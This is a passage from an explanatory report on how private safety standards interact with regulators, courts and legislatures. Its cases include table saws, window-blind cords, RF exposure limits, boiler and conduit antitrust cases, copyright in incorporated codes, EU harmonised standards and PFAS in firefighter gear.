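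Congress set no numerical threshold for "adequately" or "substantially", so the commission has to judge both. An industry can comply fully with a standard that does nothing about the hazard in dispute, and the commission can then go ahead with a rule.

A trade group that sees a rule coming can therefore try to stop it by improving its own standard. If the improved version passes the test, the commission must end its proceeding and announce that it will rely on the private standard. Since 1990 the standard has had to exist already, so a promise of one is not enough. A standard counts as existing from the day the organisation finally approves it, whatever its effective date. The commission must therefore take into account a standard approved this year even if it does not take effect until the year after next.

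Even a revision that fails the test can weaken the case for a rule. Suppose injuries from a product cost society $100 million a year and a rule would prevent all of them for $50 million. If the trade group then changes its standard in a way that prevents 60% of the injuries, the rule can prevent only the remaining $40 million in injury costs. Unless the rule also becomes less expensive, its costs will exceed its benefits.

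The commission cannot edit the text of a private standard, although an agency that supervises a private rule-writer sometimes can. The commission can send staff to the committee's meetings and write letters, and if that fails it has to write a rule.

### Table saws

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer and amateur woodworker, invented a device that stops the blade when it touches skin. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a finger touching the blade changes the signal, which triggers a spring that drives an aluminium brake block into the teeth. The user normally gets only a nick, but has to replace the brake and usually the blade.

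Gass offered the device to the large saw makers, but they did not adopt it. In April 2003 he and several others petitioned the commission to require this kind of protection on table saws, and the following year his company, SawStop, began selling its own saws. The commission voted to grant the petition in July 2006. Days later it lost its quorum, and it did not publish the advance notice until October 2011.

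Meanwhile, the manufacturers had improved the private standard, UL 987. A 2007 revision required a better blade guard that users could take apart and refit more easily. It also required a riving knife, a plate behind the blade that holds the cut open so that the wood is less likely to pinch the blade and jump back at the user. The manufacturers argued that the commission should give the new guards time to work. But a guard can't protect users when it is off the saw, and some cuts require taking it off. UL never required saws to detect skin.

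The commission proposed a rule in May 2017. Under the proposal, a spinning blade could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that stood in for a finger and approached at one metre a second (Federal Register, 2025). The probe covers that distance in 3.5 thousandths of a second, less time than a blade turning 4,000 times a minute takes to make a quarter turn. The proposal was a performance standard, so it did not require SawStop's own mechanism.

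In Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*, the National Consumers League, an advocacy group, put the toll at 54,850 blade-contact injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, and estimated the annual cost to society at more than $4 billion. The commission's staff had looked for an effect from UL's new guards and found no discernible fall in injuries. In 2017 they estimated the rule's net benefits at about $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion a year.

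Opponents concentrated on price and patents. The staff expected the rule to add $200 to $500 to the price of a small bench saw, some of which sold for less than $150. A hobbyist who could not afford the new price might keep an old saw or use a more dangerous tool. Manufacturers were more worried about having to buy patent licences from the man who had asked for the rule. Bosch had sold a rival saw with a different mechanism, but in 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred its import for infringing SawStop's patents.

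In 2024 SawStop offered to give up one important patent once a rule took effect, and manufacturers replied that it held many others. Their objection was weaker than in 2003 because some of the earliest patents had expired, but a company designing a new saw still had to design around the rest. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small firms, criticised the second version of the proposal, which the commission had published in November 2023. Its *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) called the analysis of the effects on small businesses "still deficient" and asked for another one.

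In 2025 President Trump removed three commissioners, and a court briefly reinstated them until the Supreme Court stayed its order, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*. On 20 August the commission announced that it was dropping the table saw proposal, Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reported. The acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said it would not issue rules that "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors", according to CPSC. He may have been referring to SawStop, which a German tool group has owned since 2017. The Federal Trade Commission also recommended rolling the proposal back. Consumer advocates called the withdrawal "politics and cruelty" in ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws*.

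The commission formally withdrew the proposed rule on 29 September 2025. In the notice, it wrote only that it no longer intended to issue a final rule. It did not find that UL 987 adequately reduced the risk, and it did not dispute the injury figures. After 22 years, it dropped the matter without applying the test Congress had written for choosing between a private standard and a public one. If it later decides to issue a rule, it must publish a new proposal.

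### Window blinds

Children can strangle themselves on the cords that raise and lower blinds. The commission counted at least 209 fatal and near-fatal strangulations among children aged eight and under from 2009 to 2021, or about 16 a year. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited this figure in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023), which struck down the commission's rule on blind cords.

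The trade association in the case, the WCMA, has published a voluntary standard through ANSI since 1996. Consumer groups petitioned for a mandatory rule in 2013, and the commission issued an advance notice in 2015. In 2018, the WCMA revised its standard to require that ready-made "stock" blinds be cordless or have cords that are short or out of reach.

As a result, the commission no longer needed to write its own standard for stock blinds, and it later used the private one as a basis for enforcement. CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2022) classifies hazardous cords on stock blinds as a substantial product hazard, a legal category that lets the commission seek recalls and have shipments stopped at the border.

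The 2018 revision did not apply the requirements for stock blinds to custom blinds, which made up 44% of units sold and a larger share of revenue. In January 2022 the commission proposed to extend them to custom blinds. The same month, the WCMA presented its own revision, which would ban free-hanging cords but still allow some loops and retractable cords. The WCMA asked for 75 more days to comment on the commission's proposal, but the commission refused, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022).

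The WCMA approved its revision on 15 August 2022, to take effect in June 2024. On 28 November the commission unanimously issued its rule anyway. The rule required custom blinds to be cordless, have inaccessible cords, or have cords no longer than eight inches, and gave manufacturers 180 days to comply. The WCMA challenged the rule in court, and the judges put it on hold on 10 January 2023, according to Public Citizen's *Window Covering Manufacturers Ass'n v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*.

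The WCMA argued that its standard had already reduced incidents, that its members treated the standard as mandatory, and that the commission had bypassed the process Congress set. Its opponents pointed to continuing deaths. According to the Consumer Federation of America, a two-year-old died in July 2023 while the case was pending.

The commission won the argument about the private standard. The judges accepted its finding that the WCMA's texts left children at risk, for these reasons:

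- Under the 2018 version, customers could order a cord in place of the default wand.
- Both versions relied on a device that holds a cord loop taut against the wall, and a parent might never install it. Several of the reported injuries involved loops that had one.
- The 2022 version allowed a retractable cord to extend 36 inches when pulled, which is long enough to go round a child's neck.

The judges also held that the commission could aim to eliminate the risk rather than just reduce it. This allows the commission to find private standards for other products inadequate even when those standards have prevented many injuries.

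The rule failed for other reasons. First, the commission had used its 209 incidents to estimate how many injuries the rule would prevent, but it did not publish the underlying reports during the comment period. In 123 of the incidents, it could not tell whether the blind was stock or custom. Without the reports, the WCMA could not answer its questions about the data, including whether a spike in 2009 and 2010 came from one type of shade that it had since dealt with. The commission said it was protecting victims' privacy, but the judges answered that it could have blacked out the names.

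The second problem was the price data. The commission estimated the rule's cost by multiplying an expected percentage increase by the average price of a blind, but it took the prices almost entirely from stock products. A 10% increase, for example, would add $5 to the cost of a $50 stock blind and $50 to that of a $500 custom one. The commission's low and high estimates both used these prices, so the whole range was probably too low. The judges also noticed simple errors, including a calculation in which 54.4% of 134,867 shipments came to zero.

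The third was the 180-day deadline, which at least 401 industry commenters said was not feasible. The commission's own staff recommended one or two years, depending on the product, and wrote that waiting would reduce safety very little because old blinds take years to wear out. The commission relied instead on one manufacturer's statement that 180 days would be painless.

The commission could have avoided all three mistakes by publishing redacted reports, collecting prices for custom blinds and allowing two years to comply. The judges sent the matter back, so the commission could try again. But it would now have to show that the 2022 standard, which removed free-hanging cords from custom blinds, was inadequate. A new rule would prevent fewer injuries, so its benefits would be smaller, and its costs would probably be higher than the commission had thought.

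### Radio-frequency exposure limits

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the limits on public exposure to radio waves from phones and transmitters, although it is not a health agency. In 1996 it adopted the current limits, which draw on standards from ANSI, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a private scientific body.

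The limits guard against heating. Unlike X-rays, radio waves are too weak to strip electrons from atoms, but strong ones warm the body. The experts started from experiments in which animals changed their behaviour once their bodies absorbed about 4 watts per kilogram. They divided this by ten to get a limit of 0.4 watts per kilogram for workers, and divided that by five to get 0.08 for the public. These are whole-body averages, and a separate limit applies to the small area of tissue next to a phone.

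Critics argue that weaker exposure can do harm without heating anything. A manager at the campaign group Children's Health Defense said on a podcast that the old research tested only for heat and that nobody has studied people exposed from birth to old age (Erzen, *Wireless Radiation Guidelines Are Stuck in 1996, Safety Advocate Warns*). People who live near a mast cannot get their town council to act on this argument, because federal law bars states and localities from regulating masts over their radio emissions if the masts meet the FCC's limits (quoted in Senum, *THIRTY DAYS TO EXPLAIN THIRTY YEARS*).

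In 2013 the FCC asked the public whether it should revise the limits. The IEEE, one of the bodies behind those limits, had made major changes to its own standard in 2006. The FCC closed the inquiry in December 2019 without changing anything. Environmental Health Trust, Children's Health Defense and others challenged the decision in court. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was one of the lawyers on their briefs.

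In *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), the D.C. Circuit ruled partly for the campaigners, with one judge dissenting in part. Courts give agencies wide latitude to decline to start a rulemaking, but the agency has to give a reason. The FCC had relied on statements by the Food and Drug Administration that the evidence showed no harm below the limits, but those statements did not explain why studies suggesting effects on memory, sperm or motor skills were unconvincing. The majority held that the FCC could rely on outside experts, but not on their bare conclusions. The FCC had also failed to answer a letter from the Interior Department about migratory birds.

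The gap in the FCC's reasoning affected other decisions, including how it tests phones. Its tests place a phone up to 2.5 centimetres from a mannequin's body, although people carry phones in their pockets. The FCC had defended this distance by saying that the limits have such a large safety margin that exceeding them would do no harm. That defence works only if weak exposure is harmless, and the FCC had not explained why it would be.

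The court did not find the limits unsafe and left them in force. It also accepted the FCC's explanation on cancer, which later evidence supports. A 2024 study called COSMOS followed more than 250,000 mobile phone users and found no higher risk of brain tumours among the 10% who talked the most, according to *ABD Sağlık Bakanlığı, dikkatini 5G komplo teorisine çevirdi*, an article by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. But the study does not answer the court's remaining questions, which were about children, memory, fertility and wildlife.

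The FCC had still not given the explanation five years later. Environmental Health Trust asked it to comply in April 2026 (Dreid, 2026, *Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks*). On 18 May the campaigners asked the court to order compliance within 90 days, and on 26 August the court gave the FCC 30 days to respond to that request, according to the activist group Interest of Justice (*Court orders the FCC to answer Petition in 30 days*). In September the FCC told the court that it needed more time (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Looking To Duck Mandamus In 2021 RF Exposure Order*).

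Kennedy is now the health secretary. On 17 September his department asked the public for evidence on the effects of electromagnetic fields (HHS, 2026). In *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026), IFLScience doubted that the inquiry would add much to existing studies. The FCC was also taking comments on the safety of wireless radiation until 22 October, according to Mirin's letter to a Massachusetts newspaper, *Cell phone safety deadline this week* (2026). Cole reported in *FCC Urged To Consider New Cellphone Radiation Studies* (2026) that one environmental group used the occasion to argue that the FCC must examine the science itself instead of relying on old conclusions.

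Meanwhile the agency was reducing its environmental reviews, which include a check on radio exposure. Under its existing rules, applicants generally have to prepare an environmental assessment if their equipment would exceed the exposure limits. The FCC's draft *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026) would remove many wireless installations from environmental review. The commissioners voted on 30 September to cut the reviews back substantially, according to Law360's *FCC Eases Federal Enviro Reviews Of Broadband Projects*.

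### Data, authority and time

To replace a private standard, or to defend one it has adopted, an agency needs evidence that it can show to its opponents. The CPSC has an advantage over the volunteers on standards committees, who seldom have money for research. It buys death certificates, collects hospital reports and investigates accidents. But investigators have to record the right details when the accident happens, because it is hard to establish ten years later whether, for example, a window blind was stock or custom.

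How much the agency has to prove depends on its legal authority. For cots and other durable infant products, Congress told the CPSC in 2008 to adopt the private standards, or to write stricter rules if those would further reduce the risk of injury. The CPSC does not have to show that these rules are the least burdensome option or that their benefits bear a reasonable relationship to their costs. The table saw and window blind proposals had to meet both tests, and much of the opposition to them was about cost.

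An agency has to finish a rule while enough of its members still support it, but it also needs time to check its calculations. By law, the CPSC should publish a proposal within 12 months of an advance notice and a final rule within 60 days of the proposal, but it can extend both periods for good cause. It published its first table saw proposal more than five years after the advance notice, and the rule was still unfinished when the commission's majority changed. The commission took less than 11 months to go from proposal to final rule on blinds, and it lost in court partly because it had rushed. Trade groups have an easier task. The WCMA's 2022 revision went from first presentation to approval in about seven months, and the WCMA did not have to prove that the benefits justified the costs.

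## Taking a dispute to court

Nobody can sue a standards committee just for setting the wrong safety limit. A plaintiff has to show that somebody broke a law, usually one about something other than safety, such as competition, copyright or trade. If an agency has adopted the standard, judges can review the agency's reasons, as they did with window blinds. They can also consider whether the government handed too much power to a private body, under the American private nondelegation doctrine. Lawsuits about the standards body, its members or its text need other grounds, such as competition law. Standards bodies were worried enough about competition law that Congress eventually acted to protect them.

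### A misleading reading of the boiler code

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that 46 states had adopted by the early 1980s. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a small company, then introduced a version with a time delay and in 1971 won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

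John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay complied. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply to the question he had helped draft. He treated the reply as unofficial, which let him bypass the rest of the subcommittee, and an ASME employee signed it without checking. Hardin wrote that with a delay there was "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was misleading, because a cutoff mounted high enough can allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

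Hydrolevel complained. In 1972 ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary. ASME later investigated and concluded that its officials had behaved properly, but it did not discover James's part in the letter. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it kept the lawsuit but sold everything else it owned for salvage value.

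ASME argued that it had not approved the scheme and had gained nothing from it. The U.S. Supreme Court held it liable anyway in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). Hardin had "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders could reasonably take his answer as ASME's, and ASME's reputation made the letter so damaging. The majority also reasoned that only ASME could supervise its volunteers systematically, and that it would have a reason not to supervise them if it were liable only for conduct it had approved.

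Justice Powell, one of three dissenters, pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that a single dishonest answer had exposed the whole organisation to triple damages, the usual award in American competition cases. The majority left open what would happen to a body that had interpreted its code in good faith and with reasonable support on safety grounds.

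### Packing a vote, and the right to lobby

The steel companies that packed NFPA's annual meeting in 1980 made electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors. Almost all conduit was steel. Indian Head had begun to sell a plastic version, and an NFPA panel had approved a proposal to allow it in the next National Electrical Code. The proposal still needed a simple majority of the members at the meeting.

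Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with others in the industry to stop Indian Head's proposal. They recruited 230 people to join NFPA and vote no, and spent more than $100,000 on their memberships and attendance. Allied's own recruits included the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke in the debate. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, it would have passed by 390 to 164 without them. NFPA's board rejected Indian Head's appeal, finding that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them.

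Scientists had reason to fear that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in high-rise buildings, and the jury found that Allied had acted partly because it believed the product was unsafe. The jury still found that Allied had unreasonably restrained trade, and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in lost profits, which the law would triple to $11.4 million.

Allied argued in its defence that it had been lobbying. In Noerr, a 1961 case, the Supreme Court had refused to apply competition law to railways that ran a deceptive publicity campaign to obtain laws against truckers. Under that ruling, people may act together to ask the government for a law, even one that would ruin their competitors. Allied pointed out that states and cities routinely adopted NFPA's code and lacked the expertise to second-guess it, so the most effective way to influence the law on conduit was to influence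 the code.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that this argument had some force but rejected it by seven votes to two. No government had given NFPA official authority, and many of the people voting had money at stake. Unlike the railways, which had tried to persuade independent lawmakers, the steel companies had cast the deciding votes themselves. The majority also reasoned that if a wish to influence government were enough to protect a company, competitors could fix prices and say that they were only suggesting a rate to the regulator. Following NFPA's rules did not excuse Allied either, since an association cannot excuse its members' conduct by adopting rules without adequate safeguards.

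Justice White warned in dissent that people who help write safety codes would now risk antitrust liability, although they write the codes for governments to adopt. The majority admitted that the case was "close to the line" and limited its holding to voters with an economic interest, in associations of companies that trade in the market concerned. The damages covered sales that Indian Head lost through the code's own influence on buyers, inspectors and insurers, but not sales it lost because governments adopted the code. A steel company may still present accurate evidence to NFPA and join its competitors in lobbying city councils. The city networks that signed up voters for the model energy code in 2019 would have been hard to sue on this basis, because they had no product to protect.

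NFPA itself, not the lawsuit, put plastic conduit into the code, for buildings under three storeys in the 1984 edition and for all buildings in the 1987 edition.

### Lower damages for standards bodies

In 2004 Congress reduced the antitrust risk to standards bodies by amending the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. Courts must now judge a body's standards work by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, instead of treating any of it as automatically illegal. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of starting work on a standard owes a successful plaintiff only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. A defendant who wins can recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous.

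The Act covers interpreting a standard as well as writing one, so ASME could today seek protection under it for an answer like Hardin's. It does not protect the companies on the committee, so Allied Tube would still owe triple damages. Companies that cooperate outside a standards body can get similar protection for joint research and testing, but generally not for agreements that restrict what each of them sells. For example, AI laboratories probably could not rely on the Act if they agreed with one another to delay releasing their models.

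According to the official notes in the U.S. Code, Congress believed that standards bodies "do not stand to benefit" from antitrust violations. The majority in Hydrolevel had taken a different view, because ASME gained fees, prestige and influence from its codes. Congress was more concerned about legal bills. It found that standards bodies named as co-defendants seldom lost but had little money to defend themselves, and might cut back their work.

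Only someone whose business or property has suffered a loss can claim these damages. A manufacturer that a standard keeps out of the market can claim them, but the parents of a child injured on a surface that met a lax standard cannot.

### Copyright in a standard that has become law

Critics need to read a standard before they can challenge it, and standards bodies usually charge for the text. Several American lawsuits have tested whether these bodies can still charge for a standard after a government has made it binding.

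Peter Veeck ran a website about north Texas and posted the building codes of two small towns, Anna and Savoy. A forerunner of the International Code Council had written the model code that both towns adopted, and it told him to take the code down. In 2002 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled nine to six that a model code enters the public domain once a government enacts it. The judges distinguished enacted codes from standards that a law merely cites, so they did not settle the copyright status of the thousands of documents that agencies incorporate by reference.

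Public.Resource.Org, a Californian non-profit, posted many of those documents online. ASTM, NFPA and a society of heating and cooling engineers sued it in 2013. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that publishing incorporated standards non-commercially is fair use, according to the Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc.* Fair use is a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent but leaves the copyright in place. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original.

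UpCodes tested the limits of that ruling because it is a business. It lets anyone with a free account read building codes and the standards they cite, and charges for extras such as annotation and AI tools. In 2024 it posted ten ASTM standards that the 2018 International Building Code cites and that Philadelphia and other places enforce. ASTM sued and asked for an order to stop it while the case continued. The Third Circuit refused on 7 April 2026, reasoning that ASTM publishes standards to tell industry about best practice while UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is, according to LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes' Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026). The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the judges mistook the company's stated mission for the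 purpose of its copying.

The standards bodies' main reply is that free copies could reduce their funding. ASTM pays for its work by selling and licensing standards, and it may write fewer if that income falls. The Third Circuit accepted that this could harm the public, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* (2026) notes that the court had no figures on how much of ASTM's revenue comes from standards that governments have incorporated into law. ASTM had already replaced nine of the ten standards, and UpCodes does not post a new edition until a law adopts it, so engineers who need the current edition still have to buy it. The funding argument is plausible, but it depends on sales records that the bodies hold. The ruling was preliminary, so ASTM still has a chance to produce them.

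Meanwhile, the bodies have asked Congress to settle the question. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Senate's *Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes Act of 2026* (2026), known as the Pro Codes Act, and the House has a similar bill. Under both bills, a standard incorporated into law would keep its copyright if the public could read it online for free. An earlier version reached the House floor in 2024 but did not become law.

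The two main witnesses at a House Judiciary Committee hearing, *Protecting U.S. Leadership in Codes Development and Enhancing Public Access* (2026), both came from standards bodies but disagreed about the bill. James Pauley, NFPA's president, supported it and said no viable alternative would preserve the bodies' independence. Venneri, testifying for ASME, said the bill's requirement to post standards free would favour some business models and undermine others. ASME sells complex engineering standards to a limited number of manufacturers, so it has more to lose from free reading than a publisher of building codes. The Association of Research Libraries (ARL) opposed the bill for the opposite reason, that nobody should own the law.

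### Harmonised standards as part of EU law

European courts reached the question of access through a building dispute. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin, using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under the floors. The rock contained pyrite, which swells when it reacts with air and moisture. The building cracked, and the builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs. The contract required rock that met an Irish standard, which implemented a harmonised European one (RENFORCE Blog, 2017). The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court had the power to interpret a text written by a private body.

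In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a standard written by CEN formed part of EU law, because the Commission had requested it and supervised the process, and the publication of its reference gave it legal effects. This did not decide the builder's claim, because national law alone governs whether such a standard adds an implied term to a private contract, according to EU Law Radar. The judges also did not consider whether the standard's limit on sulphur was a good one.

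The James Elliott Construction ruling lets any national court that has to apply a harmonised standard ask the EU Court of Justice what the standard means, and the answer is binding across the EU. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, took the ruling as a sign that the Court would also review whether standards are lawful. The *Legal Opinion on the European System of Harmonised Standards* takes the narrower view that the ruling concerns only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts.

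That narrower reading became harder to defend in 2024. Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, an Irish campaign group, had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect CEN's commercial interest in its copyright, according to *Is It Really All About the Money*. A lower EU court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned that ruling (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys*, 2024). The judges found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards form part of EU law, and this time they were ruling on an appeal rather than answering a national court's question.

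The judges did not rule on whether the standards could have copyright. Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stressed this and welcomed their decision not to follow an adviser who wanted to exclude such protection. According to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024), the campaigners' lawyers claimed that the system would need "a full reset" because national bodies could no longer sell what the Commission had to give away. ISO and the IEC have sued the Commission for granting access to documents they own. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), they argue that the Commission failed to consult them and did not assess separately whether the public interest in disclosure extends to international standards.

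### When judges look at the safety decision

The available claims differ in who can bring them and in what the judges examine:

| Claim | Who can bring it | What the judges examine | What a winner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law (US) | A business that lost money | How members used the process | Damages |
| Copyright (US) | The standards body, against whoever copied | Whether the copying is fair use | An order to stop, or the right to keep posting |
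| Access to documents (EU) | Any EU citizen or resident | Whether the public interest outweighs the owner's | The text |
| Meaning of a harmonised standard (EU) | A party to a national case | The wording and legal effect | A binding interpretation |
| Free movement of goods (EU) | A trader shut out of a market | Whether the requirement is justified and proportionate | Market access or damages |
| Negligence | An injured person | Whether the safety decision was reasonable | Damages |
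| Review of an agency's rule (US) | People the rule affects | The agency's evidence and reasons | A cancelled or reconsidered rule |

An injured person can challenge a safety decision in court more directly than anyone else, but claims against standards bodies seldom succeed. William Snyder caught HIV from a blood transfusion in 1984, before a direct test for the virus existed. The American Association of Blood Banks, whose standards most blood banks followed, had not recommended an indirect test that would have caught some infected donations. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict that the association was partly to blame, noting that regulators and hospitals relied heavily on its standards. Other American courts have rejected similar claims. In 1985, for example, a New York judge dismissed one against a tyre industry association because it had no control over what manufacturers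 produced.

Traders in Europe can challenge the substance of a private body's decision in court if that body controls access to a market. The German gas and water association DVGW certified copper water-pipe fittings made by Fra.bo, an Italian company. DVGW then introduced a new test that kept the rubber seal in water at 110°C for 3,000 hours, or 125 days. Fra.bo did not put its fittings through the test, and DVGW refused to renew the certificate. German law presumed that certified fittings were acceptable, and a manufacturer without a certificate had little hope of selling there.

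In 2012 the Court of Justice held that the treaty rules on free movement of goods applied to DVGW, even though it was a private body that the government did not control. A national court could therefore ask whether public health justified a test that long, or whether a shorter one would protect people equally well. This kind of claim helps companies that find a requirement too strict, but not consumers who find it too lenient, because a lenient test creates no trade barrier.

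Governments can challenge a lenient standard through the Commission and then sue if it refuses to act. Germany objected that European standards for floors and storage tanks did not adequately cover emissions of dangerous substances. It asked the Commission to withdraw the standards or let Germany add its own requirements, and lost its final appeal in 2020. Private campaigners can rarely bring such a case, because they must normally show that the Commission's decision affects them directly and individually. Critics of the EU's AI standards have instead complained to the European Ombudsman, who can investigate EU institutions but cannot annul a standard.

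A Dutch campaign against youth smoking came closer than most to replacing a private test through the courts. EU law limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide cigarettes can emit, and requires manufacturers to measure them using ISO's methods. Those methods don't adequately account for smokers' fingers and lips covering part of the filter. Courthouse News' *Cigarette showdown at EU court ends with a twist* describes a study by the Dutch public health institute finding that more intense testing could put virtually every filter cigarette on the Dutch market over the limits.

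In 2018 the campaigners' foundation asked the Dutch product safety authority to enforce the limits properly, and the authority refused. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the ISO standards could not bind the general public because the EU had not published them, but that they could bind companies with access to them (Debrecen Sun's *Filter cigarettes*). A Rotterdam court then decided that the foundation did not have to accept ISO's method, and the authority appealed.

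On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) that people must have free access to such standards and that the EU must bear the cost. But the foundation had obtained the official text, so it could not insist on another method. The campaigners therefore lost the argument that had worked in Rotterdam, and nobody else will be able to use it once the EU makes the standards free for everyone to read. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the ruling because it left copyright untouched. The judges did not decide whether ISO's method measures what smokers inhale, and the method will stay in the law unless the EU's legislators change it.

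## When legislatures override private standards

Legislators leave most private standards alone. When they step in, they can ban something a standard allows, delete something it requires, or forbid towns to adopt part of it. They can also move a deadline, as the EU did with its AI Act when the supporting standards were late. The people who ask legislators to act may have just lost inside the standards body. In the United States, firefighters went to legislators to get stricter rules for their clothing, and home builders did so to remove a requirement for fire sprinklers.

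### The light test for firefighters' gear

American firefighters wear jackets and trousers with three layers: an outer shell, a thermal liner next to the body and, between them, a thin moisture barrier that keeps out water, chemicals and infected blood. From its 2007 edition, NFPA 1971, the NFPA standard for this clothing, included a light test in which a laboratory shone ultraviolet light on the barrier for 40 hours and then checked whether it still kept water out. Only barriers containing PFAS passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Effort to Rid Fire Gear of ‘Forever Chemicals’ Fails Key Vote* (2021).

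PFAS are a family of thousands of man-made fluorine compounds that repel water and oil and hardly break down. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one of them, PFOA, as a human carcinogen. The barriers contain a different one, PTFE, the plastic on non-stick pans. The firefighters' union said PTFE can give off PFOA when heated. W. L. Gore, which makes the barrier material, denied that it breaks down in the conditions barriers normally face. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame found high levels of PFAS in jackets and trousers, and signs that the chemicals were moving from the barrier into the inner liner. Those findings don't show how much PFAS gets into a firefighter's body.

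The case for the light test was also weak. It rested on a master's thesis from 2000, whose author thanked employees of Lion, a gear manufacturer, for their support. Her statistical analysis "did not show significant results", E&E News reported. A Lion executive replied that the thesis had reproduced damage seen in one brand of barrier after two or three years of use.

The International Association of Fire Fighters (IAFF) had supported the standard for more than a decade, according to Legal Newsline's *Firefighters pursue lawsuit over safety gear standard they once supported*. In January 2021 its members voted 1,472 to 4 to oppose PFAS in their gear, and in June the union asked NFPA for an emergency amendment deleting the test. The amendment had the support of 179 of 182 public comments, according to the union's court complaint (IAFF, 2023).

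An emergency amendment needs three-quarters of the technical committee to agree that it has merit and is urgent. The union's proposal failed on both counts. The union appealed, and NFPA's *Standards Council Decision (Final)* (2021) found no "clear and substantial basis" for overturning the vote. Opponents of the proposal had warned that without the test, barriers might let water and blood through. The council told a task group that included the union to work faster on the problem.

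The vote doesn't fit well with the union's claim that the manufacturers were to blame. NFPA said only two of about 12 committee members from the fire service voted for the amendment, while four of the seven manufacturers who voted supported it. Lion's representative abstained on the merits and voted against treating the change as urgent.

In March 2023 the union sued NFPA in Massachusetts, where NFPA is based. It alleged negligence, unfair business practices and a conspiracy with Lion and Gore. A year later the judge dismissed the conspiracy claim, finding no facts that plausibly suggested one, but let the other two go ahead (IAFF (2024)).

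### State bans and a revised standard

By then state legislators had taken up PFAS in firefighter gear. Connecticut's governor signed the first state ban in June 2024, according to ChemLinked's *Connecticut regulates PFAS in consumer products*. Massachusetts followed in August with *An Act Relative to the Reduction of Certain Toxic Chemicals*, which takes effect a year earlier than Connecticut's ban. Illinois was third by the count in the IAFF union's *Illinois bans PFAS in fire fighter gear with new law* (2025). Pennsylvania chose a milder rule, according to WPSU's *Pennsylvania restricts use of PFAS chemicals in firefighting foam* (2026).

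| State | Signed | What the law does about gear with added PFAS |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 5 June 2024 | Sellers must notify buyers from 2026; sales ban from 1 January 2028 |
| Massachusetts | 15 August 2024 | Sellers must notify buyers from 2025; sales ban from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | 15 August 2025 | Sellers must notify buyers from 2026; sales ban from 1 January 2027 |
| California | 6 October 2025 | A state safety board must consider stricter rules by 1 January 2028 |
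| Pennsylvania | October 2026 | Manufacturers must attach a warning label |

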